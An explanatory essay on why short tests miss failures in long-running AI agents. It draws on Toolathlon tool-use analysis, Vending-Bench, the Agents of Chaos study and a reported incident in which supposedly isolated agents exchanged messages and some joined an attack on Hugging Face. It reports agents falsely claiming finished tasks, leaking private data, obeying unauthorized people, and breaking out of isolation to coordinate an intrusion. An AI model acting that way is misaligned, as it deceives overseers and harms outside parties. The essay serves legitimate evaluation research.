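METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, whereas a system like the Patriot deteriorates the longer it runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour task may take an agent only one hour. METR says explicitly that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act by itself.

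The two kinds of time can differ even more in ordinary use. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that answers customers' emails for a month might never get one that would take a person more than ten minutes, yet its notes grow and its promises to customers accumulate. Its horizon on fresh tasks would help predict how well it answers the first email, but would be much less useful for predicting how well it answers the ten-thousandth.

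### Gradual deviation

Researchers have to look inside the runs to see whether failures build up. Wilson Lee (2026) did this in *Capable but Unreliable*, using public records from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. The tasks took about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three complete runs, 515 included both a success and a failure. Comparing the successful and failed runs within each of these combinations holds the model and task constant.

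For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, not counting runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of different tools in either the run or the list. If the list has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

By the end, successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference was not statistically significant 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through, barely significant at 75%, and clear at the end. A tester who stopped these runs halfway would have had little chance of predicting from their choice of tools which ones would fail.

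Lee also found that after a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. He concludes that deviations reinforce themselves and gradually cause failure. But if each call depended only on the one before, a deviation would raise the chance of another by only about 5 points two calls later (0.227²) and 1 point three calls later. For a deviation early in a run to cause failure near the end, it must have a more lasting effect, such as leaving a wrong entry in a file.

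Lee's claim that the link between deviation and failure is causal seems too strong. Lee reasons that only chance separates a model's good runs from its bad ones, but chance affects everything in a run, including whether the agent misreads a document. An agent that misread one might fail for that reason and also try unusual tools while trying to recover, which would make the unusual tools a symptom of the failure.

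A symptom can still be a useful warning. Lee estimates that checking runs three-quarters of the way through and restarting the one-third that had deviated most would raise the success rate of those runs by 8.8 percentage points. But restarting a run doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* to test whether agents stay coherent over a long period of simple work. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. A full run uses more than 20 million tokens. The agent can consult only its recent history directly, so it has tools for keeping notes.

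Results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original tests, averaged about $2,200 in cash and inventory at the end of its five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model broke down in some runs. Typically, an agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then acted on the mistake for the rest of the run. In one case, an agent that wrongly believed it had closed the business reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

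Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when an agent breaks down and when its history stops fitting in its memory, so running an agent slightly past its memory limit may not reveal the failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 simulated days on average, so a one-month trial would have missed many of the breakdowns.

A second version, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge or fail to deliver. It ranks models by their average final bank balance over five runs. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with less than $600. Newer models are clearly better at the job, but an average balance is a poor measure of breakdowns. If one run in five ended with nothing, the average would be only 20% lower than if all five had gone well.

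### Agents among people and other agents

A simulated supplier can do only what its programmers thought of. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents lasting memory, email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days, which a one-hour test could not have shown. The study does not show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not count the opportunities for each kind.

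Some failures can't happen when testers run one agent at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Agents that communicate are not statistically independent runs. If 1,200 isolated agents each complete a test without a serious failure, the zero-failure bound is 0.25% per agent. If the agents can share plans, the test is closer to a single run of one large system, and one clean run provides almost no evidence about how often such a system will fail.
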